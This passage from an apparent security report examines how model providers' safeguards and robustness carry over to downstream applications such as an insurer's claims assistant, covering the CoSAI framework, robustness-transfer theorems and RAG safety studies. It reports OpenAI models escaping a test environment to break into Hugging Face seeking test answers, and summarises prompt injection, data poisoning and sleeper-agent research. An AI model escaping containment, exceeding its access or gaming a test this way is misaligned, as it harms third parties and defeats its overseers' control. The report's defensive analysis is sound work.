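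| AI information | Data classification, privacy, what an agent may see | The organisation and the model provider | Data lineage, consent records |
| AI application | Design, guardrails, connections to tools and data | The application developer and any supplier of an agent platform | Safety tests, agent logs |
| AI platform | Serving the model, computing infrastructure | The cloud supplier and the model provider | Audit reports, guardrail settings |
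| AI model provider | Training data, model development, known weaknesses | The model provider | Model cards, red-team reports |

Each component of a layer should have exactly one party that answers for the outcome, though others may do some of the work. Some layers have two accountable parties because they contain several components. CoSAI (2026) says it wants to end the finger-pointing after an incident, when the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model.

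CoSAI works through a case similar to the insurer's, in which a prompt injection gets past the guardrails of a customer service chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud supplier is accountable for the isolation that limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer is accountable for guardrails, input checks and data access controls. The organisation that deploys the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data, deciding which data the chatbot could reach, and responding to the incident. The insurer both builds and deploys its assistant, so it would hold the last two roles.

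This division is useful, but a provider can be accountable for a weakness that it has documented honestly and cannot fully repair. The insurer then inherits the weakness with the model and has to rely on data access controls to contain it. CoSAI also leaves penalties and compensation to law and contracts. Its contributors include Anthropic and Meta, which have an interest in how responsibility is divided, although the framework does hold providers accountable for the model's own susceptibility.

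The rule of one accountable party also weakens for applications that act with the least supervision. CoSAI sorts agents into levels from 0, where the software only supplies information, to 5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At levels 4 and 5, the application developer shares accountability for the agent's behaviour with the company that supplies the agent platform. An assistant that approves payments of up to 500 euros without a signature, and involves staff only in exceptional cases, fits level 4. If the insurer bought its agent software from another company, the two would share accountability for a bad payment under the framework. The insurer would need a contract to settle which of them repairs the fault and who bears the loss.

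The minimum evidence that CoSAI lists for a model provider includes red-team results, a model card and an inventory of software components. For a cloud supplier, it includes a summary of penetration tests, deadlines for incident response and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor examines whether controls worked over a period of time. The cloud items are routine in procurement, but the insurer would have to negotiate for the red-team results.

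### Control by control

CoSAI assigns responsibility for most of the controls an application depends on. When the developer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented machines, CoSAI instead treats the developer as the owner of every layer above the bare infrastructure. The table applies these assignments to the insurer.

| Control | Provider hosts the model | Developer hosts an open-weight model |
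|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | Carries over | Nothing secret to protect, except a version the developer has fine-tuned |
| Integrity of model files | Carries over, but the developer cannot check it | Shared: the publisher signs the file and the developer verifies it |
| Isolation between customers | Carries over between companies, but not between the developer's own users | The cloud host separates its tenants; the rest is the developer's |
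| Access keys | Shared | The developer's |
| Logging | Shared | The developer's |
| Input filtering | Shared | The developer's, apart from refusals trained into the weights |
| Permissions on data and tools | Stays with the developer | Stays with the developer |

#### Weights and model files

The insurer benefits fully from the provider's protection of the model's weights without having to do anything. This barely shortens its own risk assessment, however, because a stolen model mainly endangers the provider's business and the public. Theft affects the insurer indirectly, since someone who holds the weights can study the model for as long as they like before attacking an application that uses it. With an open-weight model, anyone can do that from the day of release. If the insurer fine-tunes such a model on old claims files, its version may retain details from them, and the insurer has to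 protect that version itself.

Integrity means that the model in use is the one the provider tested. A customer of a hosted service cannot inspect the file and has to trust the provider's controls and auditors. A developer that hosts its own copy can and must check the file itself. CoSAI expects publishers to sign their models cryptographically and whoever runs a model to verify the file when loading it. A valid signature proves who released the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher's own training was clean.

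The software that loads the model needs protection too. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in a widely used library that let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Nearly two months earlier, Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, described a similar flaw in another library, Transformers, that could expose credentials. Red teaming the model would not have found any of these flaws. The provider is responsible for updating this software if it hosts the model, but an insurer that hosts the model itself needs staff who notice such reports and install the fixes.

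#### Isolation and access keys

Cloud suppliers keep their customers' data and processes apart, so that one company cannot read another's. The insurer gets this protection, but the provider treats all of the insurer's policyholders as a single customer. Even if the provider's isolation never fails, the model could still show Mr Kaya's medical notes to Ms Weber, so the fifth hazard on the insurer's list, disclosing one customer's file to another, remains. The insurer has to make its own software fetch only the files of the person who has logged in.

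Access keys, the secret codes that identify an application to a service, are a typical shared control. The provider issues them, lets customers limit and revoke them, and protects its own records, while the customer decides who holds them and where they are kept. The provider's hardening therefore does little for a customer whose key is publicly exposed. In its review of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

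#### Logging and filtering

A provider can log the requests that reach its model, but it usually cannot see whether a payment went through or who overruled the assistant. CoSAI wants records of each tool call and its details, communication between agents, human interventions and attempts to exceed permissions. Much of this information exists only inside the application. To reconstruct events after a bad payment, the insurer would need both sets of logs and a common identifier to match them. The insurer also has to decide how long to keep them, because claims conversations contain personal data. CoSAI makes the platform supplier responsible for offering adjustable retention periods and the customer's governance staff responsible for setting them.

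CoSAI divides responsibility for filters in a similar way, making the model provider accountable for general content moderation and the application developer for the application's own safety systems. A provider's filter can catch a request for poison in any application, but it lacks the application-specific rule that a repair bill should never contain instructions about approving payments. Providers also offer detectors for prompt injection, which the developer may have to switch on.

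A developer who downloads a model's weights doesn't get any of the filters that the provider runs outside the model. CoSAI warns that the developer must then supply all guardrails and monitoring. The download does include the model's trained refusals, which provide some protection. But a score that the provider measured with its filters running applies to the model with those filters, not to the downloaded model alone.

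#### Permissions

The insurer decides which documents the assistant can open, which tools it can call and how much it can pay. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for connections to data and tools, and the using organisation responsible for the business rules. The model has only the permissions that the insurer's software grants it, whether it is an open-weight model on the insurer's own machines or a hosted model on the provider's.

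This control deserves most of the insurer's security budget, because it keeps working when the model fails. If the payment software checks each claim against a cap per customer and a daily total, a forged letter that gets past the model still cannot push payments beyond those limits. The checks have to sit outside the model, because the model may not follow a system prompt instruction to stay below 500 euros. A payment system with that limit built in enforces it whatever the model outputs.

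Companies also tend to pay for what their chatbots say, whoever trained the model. CoSAI cites Air Canada, which had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot, with no intruder involved, misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares. The insurer's fourth hazard, a wrong answer about water damage, is the same kind of error, and none of the seven controls would prevent it.

### When everyone depends on the same supplier

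If many applications depend on one provider's protection, a failure there can affect all of them at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 companies run their own servers and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious break-in per year. On average, two of them have one each year. If all 100 move to a provider with better security, the chance falls to 0.5%, but a break-in there exposes every customer.

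| | 100 separate servers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each company per year | 2% | 0.5% |
| Average number of companies hit per year | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that ten or more are hit in the same year | about 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 200 |

Every company in the example is right to move, since its own risk falls by three quarters, but the chance of a mass failure becomes about 145 times as large. That increase matters to a regulator or a reinsurer. The companies should also account for it in their recovery plans, because after a mass failure 100 victims would be looking for the same forensic experts and the same replacement service in the same week. A developer that counts the provider's security as a reduction in its own risk should also write down what it would do if that security failed.

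Use of open models is also concentrated. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models on its platform, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads. More people examine popular models, so someone is more likely to notice tampering, but a tampered file could also reach many applications before anyone does.

#### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested this dependence. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure, reached some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. It was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customer data, and advised users to replace their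 access tokens and review recent account activity.

The damage was small, though it could have been worse. According to Hugging Face's later summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test they were trying to pass. The only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents had also gained permission to change some of the company's source code, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped.

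Thousands of developers had to replace their keys even though they had made no mistake. Unless they had kept their own evidence, they also had to rely on Hugging Face's assurance that the models were intact. A developer who records a cryptographic fingerprint of a model file at download can later check it against the copy in use. A developer who first downloads the file after a break-in has no earlier fingerprint to compare, and needs a signature or fingerprint from the model's publisher through a separate channel.

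The source of the attack is harder to reconcile with the claim that upstream testing protects everyone downstream. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI identified the intruders as its own models. It had been measuring how well they could attack software, with their refusals reduced and without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The models escaped a test environment that OpenAI had described as highly isolated and went looking for the answers to the test. Developers who used Hugging Face were therefore exposed to a weakness in OpenAI's test environment, even if they had never bought anything from OpenAI. One incident does not show that capability testing does more harm than good, since providers also learn from these tests which safeguards a model needs. But a provider's testing can itself put other companies at risk, and developers cannot see that risk in a system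 card that reports only the scores.

Recovery also depended on suppliers. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. The company advised vetting, before an emergency, a capable model that can run locally, but it did not present the episode as an argument against filters. For the insurer, this means that a provider's filter that may help on most days can hinder the response to an incident.

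Customers can limit the damage only if they hear about a failure and know that it concerns them. FedRAMP used to require cloud suppliers to report every security incident within an hour. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the deadline now depends on the service's certification class and a five-step rating of the effect on customers. Since November, FedRAMP's public marketplace has also listed the outside resources each service depends on, separating certified from uncertified ones. The insurer could use such a list to discover that its main and backup suppliers rely on the same third company.

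#### Hidden faults from training

Attackers can plant a fault in a model before its release, because providers train on text from the public web and some of that text may come from people who want to influence the result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden behaviour at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The behaviour was harmless, with the models producing gibberish when a particular phrase appeared. The experiment leaves open whether so few documents would be enough for today's much larger models or for more complicated behaviour, but it is evidence against the hope that a bigger training set dilutes the effect of planted documents.

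Later training may not remove such a fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully only when given a cue, then applied standard safety training. The harmful behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which the researchers provoked the behaviour and trained against it, sometimes taught the model to recognise its cue more precisely, which made the fault harder to find. Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment does not measure how often such faults occur in real models.

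Both results limit what can be concluded from a clean test report. If a cue turns up by chance in one test prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have only about a 1% chance of including it (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.01), and whoever planted the fault can choose a rarer cue. Providers can do better than random prompting by tracing the origin of training data and examining the model's internal workings, and CoSAI accordingly makes them accountable for verifying their data sources. The insurer can do neither with a hosted model, but its payment limits apply to both hidden behaviours and forged letters, and it can enforce them without knowing which it faces.

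## Can robustness trained into a model be proved to carry over to new tasks?

Besides securing its servers, a provider can train its model to resist misleading inputs. Much of the research on such training concerns image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photo by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

Adversarial training is one of the most reliable defences. At each step, whoever trains the model searches for the small change to each input that hurts the current model most, then adjusts the model to answer correctly anyway. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, write the goal as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

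choose θ to minimise the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's weights. The attacker adds a change δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Ordinary training minimises the same average with δ fixed at zero.

Adversarial training is slow because it has to search for the worst change. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, cite a small image model that took 1 hour to train normally on a single graphics processor and could take more than 20 hours to train adversarially. Some defences need less computing, but many of them failed when researchers tried stronger attacks. Anyone who wants a robust classifier therefore usually has to repeat adversarial training for every new task.

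Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, describe the alternative that many hope for, in which a large company pays for adversarial training once and recovers the money through licences or API fees. Every downstream task would then inherit the robustness at no extra cost, and *c* in the cost formula for shared tests would be close to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that adversarial training could be too expensive even for a rich provider, since ordinary pretraining of GPT-3 alone cost up to an estimated $4.6 million. Even if a provider pays, developers benefit only if the robustness carries over to their own tasks.

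### Early tests on image classifiers

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, adversarially trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They then replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer on ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Under attack, the new classifier labelled 22.66% of images correctly, compared with 0.01% for a normally trained ImageNet model adapted in the same way and 53.11% for a model trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 itself. Adapting the robust model thus gave a little under half the robustness of task-specific adversarial training, without requiring the developer to create adversarial examples.

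Robustness carried over better when the new task resembled the old one. The same researchers trained a robust model on half the classes of CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. When they trained a new last layer for those same classes, accuracy under attack was 25.16%, compared with 15.86% when they trained one for the other half. But when the new task had very few training images per class, inherited robustness worked better than adversarial training on the task itself.

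Salman and colleagues use "transfer better" in their paper's title to refer to ordinary accuracy, not robustness. Across 12 image datasets, robust models generally matched or beat normal ones as a starting point for new classifiers. The best value of ε was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 but about 0.3 or less for most of the others. A provider that releases one model for everybody has to choose a single ε, even though developers would want different ones.

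### Two theorems about inherited robustness

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) gave the first proofs of how robustness carries over to new tasks in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. They divide a classifier into two parts. The provider's part, g, turns an input x into a list of numbers g(x), called the input's representation. The developer adds a table of weights W with one row for each class. Multiplying W by g(x) gives a score for every class, f(x) = W g(x), and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

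An attack on the input can affect the developer's layer only by moving the representation. The researchers therefore measure how far the worst allowed attack moves it, averaged over n inputs:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖₂

The bars with a subscript 2 stand for ordinary straight-line distance. S is the adversarial sensitivity score, and a low score means that attacks barely move the representation. The first theorem uses it to limit the damage an attack can do:

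L_adv − L ≤ C₁ · w · S + C₂ · √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

L is the expected loss on unaltered inputs and L_adv is the expected loss under the worst allowed attack, so the left side is the extra loss the attack causes. C₁ limits how quickly the loss can change as the scores change, and w is the size of the developer's weights. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, C₁ is 2 and w is the length of the longest row of W. The last term is needed because S comes from a sample. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − ρ. C₂ is the largest possible loss, and with 10,000 inputs and ρ = 0.05, the last term is about 1.4% of C₂.

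The provider controls g, and the developer controls w and the inputs, so a developer can weaken a robust model's protection by adding large weights to it. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights during training, the extra loss fell in five of their six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth.

The second theorem concerns a single prediction. If the model assigns x to class y, no allowed attack can change that label as long as every allowed δ satisfies

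‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ min over j ≠ y of |f(x)_y − f(x)_j| / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

On the right, f(x)_y is the winning score, f(x)_j is the score of another class j, and W_y and W_j are the rows of weights for those two classes. The fraction is a normalised margin, which measures how far the representation is from the point where class j would win. Without the division, doubling every weight would double the margin without making the classifier any more robust.

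Suppose the insurer trains a small classifier to sort customers' photos into "water damage" and "no water damage". The classifier's two rows of weights are (2, 3) and (−1, −1), and one photo has the representation (2, 1).

- The score for water damage is 2×2 + 3×1 = 7, and the score for no water damage is −2 − 1 = −3. The gap is 10.
- The rows differ by (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The normalised margin is 10/5 = 2.

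If no allowed attack can move the representation by more than 1.5, the label is safe. If an attack can move it by 2.5 in any direction, it can reach (0.5, −1), where the scores are −2 and 0.5 and the label flips. A move of the same length to (4, −0.5) gives scores of 6.5 and −3.5, so the label stays the same. A photo that exceeds the 1.5 limit may therefore still be safe.

### Robust on which images?

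Nern and colleagues tested the theorems on two publicly available robust models, one trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-100. They added a new last layer for each of three tasks, including Intel Image, which contains photos of landscapes and buildings, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. For the ImageNet model, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. The first theorem's limit in the table leaves out the sampling term because the limit applies to the images tested.

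| New task for the ImageNet model | Sensitivity score S | Extra loss under attack | First theorem's limit (2 · w · S) | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 | 7.7 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 60 | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.4 | 213 | 87% | 0% |

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so the losses can be converted to probabilities. On Intel Image, the attack lowered the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct label from about 78% to 68%. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from about 70% to less than 0.01%. The provider's part of the model was identical in both cases.

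This happens because S depends on the inputs as well as on g. Adversarial training keeps the representation steady around images like those in the training set, but not necessarily around others. On ImageNet itself, the score was only 1.27. The researchers enlarged the Fashion-MNIST pictures from 28 pixels wide to 256, which made them blocky and unlike the photos in ImageNet. A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs. The developer would not have noticed the problem from ordinary accuracy, since 87% looks healthy.

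A developer can also change how robust a system is without changing the model. When Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels instead of 256, accuracy under attack rose from 16% to 57%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. A developer might choose the image size quickly, and no robustness report from the provider would cover every choice.

The first theorem's limits are too loose to serve as guarantees. On Intel Image, it allowed an extra loss of 7.7, about 55 times the loss that occurred. The second theorem was more useful on that dataset, where 56.2% of the test images met its condition and all of those withstood the attack. On CIFAR-10 only 0.1% met it, and on Fashion-MNIST none did.

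The sensitivity score is more promising as a warning. A developer can compute it on unlabelled pictures before building anything, and for the ImageNet model it ranked the three tasks correctly. It is still a rough guide, since the change in image size more than tripled accuracy under attack but lowered the score only from 15.7 to 12.7. The developer also needs access to the model's internal representation, which open-weight models provide but hosted ones often do not. Developers still need to check whether robustness carries over, and some cannot run this check.

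Both theorems are also much less useful for prediction if the developer retrains the whole model, because g then changes. Full retraining on CIFAR-10 cut the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%, while full retraining on Fashion-MNIST raised the ImageNet model's from 0% to 63.5%. Developers could not have predicted either result from the score computed before retraining.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison of movement and margin to speech models. The researchers made three models robust before choosing any task, then added light classifiers for recognising keywords, intentions, speakers and emotions. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, accuracy under attack rose by an average of 46.4 percentage points. They also tried full adversarial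 training for each task on one of the models. Its average accuracy under attack was about 2% with ordinary training, 46% with inherited robustness and 63% with task-specific adversarial training.

The gain depended on anticipating how developers would use the model. In speech systems, a new task often draws on a mixture of the model's internal layers, and the provider cannot know which layers it will use. Stabilising only the final layer gave the main model a gain of 22.6 points, while stabilising all the layers gave a gain of 43.8 points.

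### Learning a robust rule from examples in the prompt

Developers who build on language models often put a few solved examples into the prompt instead of adding a layer. In this approach, called in-context learning, the model works out the task from the examples without any change to its weights. Two theoretical papers address whether a model can stay robust when it learns a task this way.

The earlier one, by Kumano and colleagues, concerns a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a single simplified layer. They distinguish strong features of an input, such as an object's shape, from faint ones, such as a texture that people overlook but that still helps predict the label. Normal training makes the model rely on both, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones with a tiny change. Adversarial training makes the model rely more on the strong ones. If strong features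 are 20 times as large as faint ones, the normally trained model becomes vulnerable once the faint ones outnumber the strong by roughly 20 to 1, and the adversarially trained model at roughly 400 to 1.

Adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 72% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only from 21% to 34% on CIFAR-10. The theorem also concerned only the average margin of the predictions, which can be good even when many individual predictions are wrong.

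*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) closed that gap for one family of tasks. Each task has two classes, which form two clouds of points that mirror each other across the origin. The points are normally distributed with the same mean μ and covariance Σ (the pattern of spread) in every task, except that each task rotates the pair of clouds in a new random way. The model sees N correctly labelled examples, then classifies a new point that an attacker may shift by a limited distance.

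The result compares the model with the lowest error under attack that any classifier could reach, even one that knew the task completely. Kumano proves that a single set of weights exists whose error exceeds this minimum by at most a constant times 1/N, with high probability, on every task in the family. Doubling the number of examples halves that limit. For a model that has actually gone through adversarial training on T tasks, the limit is a constant times

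1/√T + 1/N

The provider determines T, the number of training tasks, and the developer determines N, the number of examples. If the constant were 1, then 10,000 training tasks and 100 examples would each contribute 0.01. A developer who supplied a million examples would nearly eliminate the contribution from N but would not reduce the contribution from T.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The mean is not zero, and the points have some spread in every direction.
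- The attacker cannot shift a point as far as the distance from the origin to the centre of a cloud.
- The transformer is linear, which means it leaves out the nonlinear steps of a real one, and it has at least r layers. Here r is the number of different levels of spread among the directions that help to tell the classes apart.
- The loss falls smoothly as predictions improve, as the common logistic loss does, and training finds the best possible weights within a large fixed limit.
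- The attacker alters only the new point. All the examples are clean.

Training in practice may not find the best weights. Kumano proves that a gradual training process does find them, but only for a two-layer version in which most of the weights stay fixed.

Normal training cannot match this result if r is 2 or more, even with unlimited tasks and examples. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Normal training weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 and 10, so the model relies mostly on the second feature because its variance is so low. The best rule under attack adds a number τ to each variance before dividing, and τ grows with the strength of the attack. If the attacker can shift a point by about 0.51, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.5 and 0.099.

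| Rule | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 8% | 99% |
| Best rule under attack | 15% | 31% |

More ordinary data would only reinforce the normal model's wrong weights. The table also shows that the robust rule makes almost twice as many errors as the normal model when nobody attacks. Kumano proves that this loss of ordinary accuracy persists with unlimited data under the same condition on r. If a provider builds this trade-off into a shared model, the cookery app and the insurer both lose ordinary accuracy.

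Robustness also takes more examples than ordinary accuracy. Suppose the inputs have a large number of dimensions, d, and the attacker can cancel nearly all of the difference between the classes. One example is then enough to get within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error without an attack, but getting equally close to the lowest possible error under attack takes a number of examples proportional to √d. With 10,000 dimensions, that is on the order of 100 examples, which the developer has to collect and fit into the prompt.

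Tests on artificial data fit the theory. With 1,000 examples per task, the normally trained model was 98.4% accurate without attack and 45.1% under attack, while the adversarially trained one was 94.0% and 77.6% accurate. Kumano also trained standard nonlinear transformers on photos, keeping the test classes out of training. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The models were small, with six layers, and chose between two classes, and the attacker altered a compressed description of each photo, not its pixels. The paper leaves open whether the approach works at the scale of modern foundation models.

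### Weaknesses carry over too

Developers inherit a provider's weaknesses in the same way. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) compared models adapted from a normally trained ImageNet model with models trained from scratch. On a set of pet photos, the adapted model was more accurate without attack (89.78% vs. 60.62%) but less accurate under attack (15.7% vs. 40.23%). On CIFAR-10, both models were about 95% accurate without attack, but under attack the adapted model scored 1.34% and the model trained from scratch scored 57.33%.

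The researchers then used only the ImageNet model to design a single pattern that an attacker could add to any picture. The pattern also fooled the adapted models but had little effect on models trained from scratch. An attacker who can download a popular model can therefore prepare an attack without seeing the applications built on it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) adopts this threat model, in which an attack prepared on the public model still succeeds after developers have fine-tuned their copies.

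This strengthens the case for hardening the pretrained model itself, since building on a normally trained one can leave a developer less protected than using no pretrained model at all. Adversarial training may not be the only way to make models robust. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that new classifiers built on features from image-generating models were somewhat robust without adversarial training, though less so than the best adversarially trained models.

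### From image classifiers to the claims assistant

All of these proofs assume a limit on the size of the attacker's change. That assumption makes sense for an attack that has to stay invisible in a photo. A customer who hides a paragraph of instructions in a repair bill faces no comparable limit, because the bill can contain any text. Without a limit on the change, the theorems give no useful bound on how far the representation can move, so they no longer guarantee that robustness carries over.

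The proofs also limit what the attacker can alter. In Kumano's proofs, the attacker can change the new point but not the examples, whereas the insurer's assistant reads letters and bills that outsiders wrote. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) studies attacks on the examples, which can make a simple transformer give any answer the attacker wants to an unaltered question. Adversarial training helped against these attacks too. Longer prompts helped when the attacker controlled a fixed number of examples, but not when they controlled a fixed share. By analogy, a longer claims file might weaken the effect of one forged page, but not if a customer wrote half the file.

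Some of the theory is moving closer to language. Kumano cites work by Fu and colleagues in which training against short attack strings improved resistance to longer ones. But a classifier only chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas the claims assistant writes free text, approves payments, and may carry an instruction from one step into the next. Its developer has added a system prompt, documents and a payment tool, so there is no table W whose size could go into a formula. Only experiments on such applications can show how much of a model's tested resistance remains. To prove something equivalent for the insurer, a provider would first have to state what a customer's letter may contain, but the insurer has to accept whatever its customers send.

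## Does a tested model stay as safe once it has documents and tools?

Adding documents or tools to a model doesn't change its weights, so any resistance the provider trained into them remains. But the model now receives different text and can do more with it. Several research teams have measured the effect by running the same model with and without the additions.

### Harmful questions with documents attached

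Developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to tie a model's answers to trusted sources. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested how it affects safety by putting 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, including Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions were direct requests, with no tricks to get past the models' refusals. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with five paragraphs that a keyword search had picked from the 20 million in English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, then labelled the answers safe or unsafe.

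Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers when they were given documents. The table shows eight of the 11 models. Its last column combines the previous two, weighted by how often each case occurred.

| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With harmless documents only | With at least one harmful document | With documents overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
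| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Harmful documents made unsafe answers more likely, but the search returned one for only 5.3% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, 82% of the unsafe answers came when all five retrieved paragraphs were harmless. The model gave unsafe answers in all 16 risk categories when it had documents, up from seven without them.

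An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes used harmless information in dangerous ways. For example, it used a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS to give advice on escaping pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its own memory, although it had been told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse questions asked without documents, and that a request to summarise sources is different enough that the model answers it. They did not test this explanation directly, but they did find that a single document could change a model's behaviour and that more documents usually made it worse.

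Gemma gave few harmful answers partly because it was bad at getting answers out of documents, so its good result is misleading. On ordinary questions that Wikipedia can answer, it refused 22.2% of the time and was right only 42.5% of the time, while the other models were right 64% to 78%of the time.

Adding retrieval changed the models' safety scores much more than their order. The rank correlation between the orders with and without retrieval is about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. They also suggest that retrieval makes models less safe in proportion to how unsafe they already were, but their own figures are hard to reconcile with that. The rate of unsafe answers rose about thirtyfold for Llama-3-8B and less than fourfold for GPT-4o, and it barely changed for Zephyr, whose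 developers had removed its safety training. Three models gave unsafe answers at the same rate of 0.3% without documents, but their rates with documents ranged from 1.0% to 9.2%, so their model-level scores would have given a developer no reason to prefer the safest of the three.

Retrieval did make one kind of attack less effective. Attack prompts that the researchers had optimised against a model without documents stopped working once the model also received retrieved documents. Optimising the prompts with documents included helped, but changing a prompt can change which documents the search returns, and that weakens the attack again. A developer who replays a provider's list of known jailbreaks against a RAG application could therefore get a reassuring result even though plain harmful questions succeed more often than they did without retrieval.

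### Which documents do the damage?

An and colleagues left the choice of documents to a search engine and the verdict to one classifier. In principle, the rise in unsafe answers could come from the documents' content, from the sheer length of the input, from changes in why models refuse, or from the classifier's own errors. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated these possibilities. They wrote harmful questions whose answers appear somewhere in Wikipedia, used 346 of them, and ran five small open-weight models under four conditions:

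- no documents
- documents that include the answer
- documents on the same topic that do not include it
- random documents on safe subjects, such as gardening.

The first measure was how often a model answered the harmful question correctly.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
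| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

Some of the questions concern historical events, so a correct answer is not always harmful. The researchers therefore also had three automated judges rate each response, and counted it as unsafe if at least two judged it unsafe. The resulting rates of unsafe responses were lower than the rates in the table, but every model's rate was again highest when the documents contained the answer.

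That makes unsafe content the main cause. Length alone doesn't explain the effect, because every model was safer with random documents than with none. The evidence that harmless documents make models less safe is weaker than An and colleagues' study suggested. With documents that were on the right topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly their original rate of unsafe responses or fell below it. Phi's rate rose slightly, and only Qwen became clearly more dangerous. One of Qwen's responses stated that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it from the model's memory.

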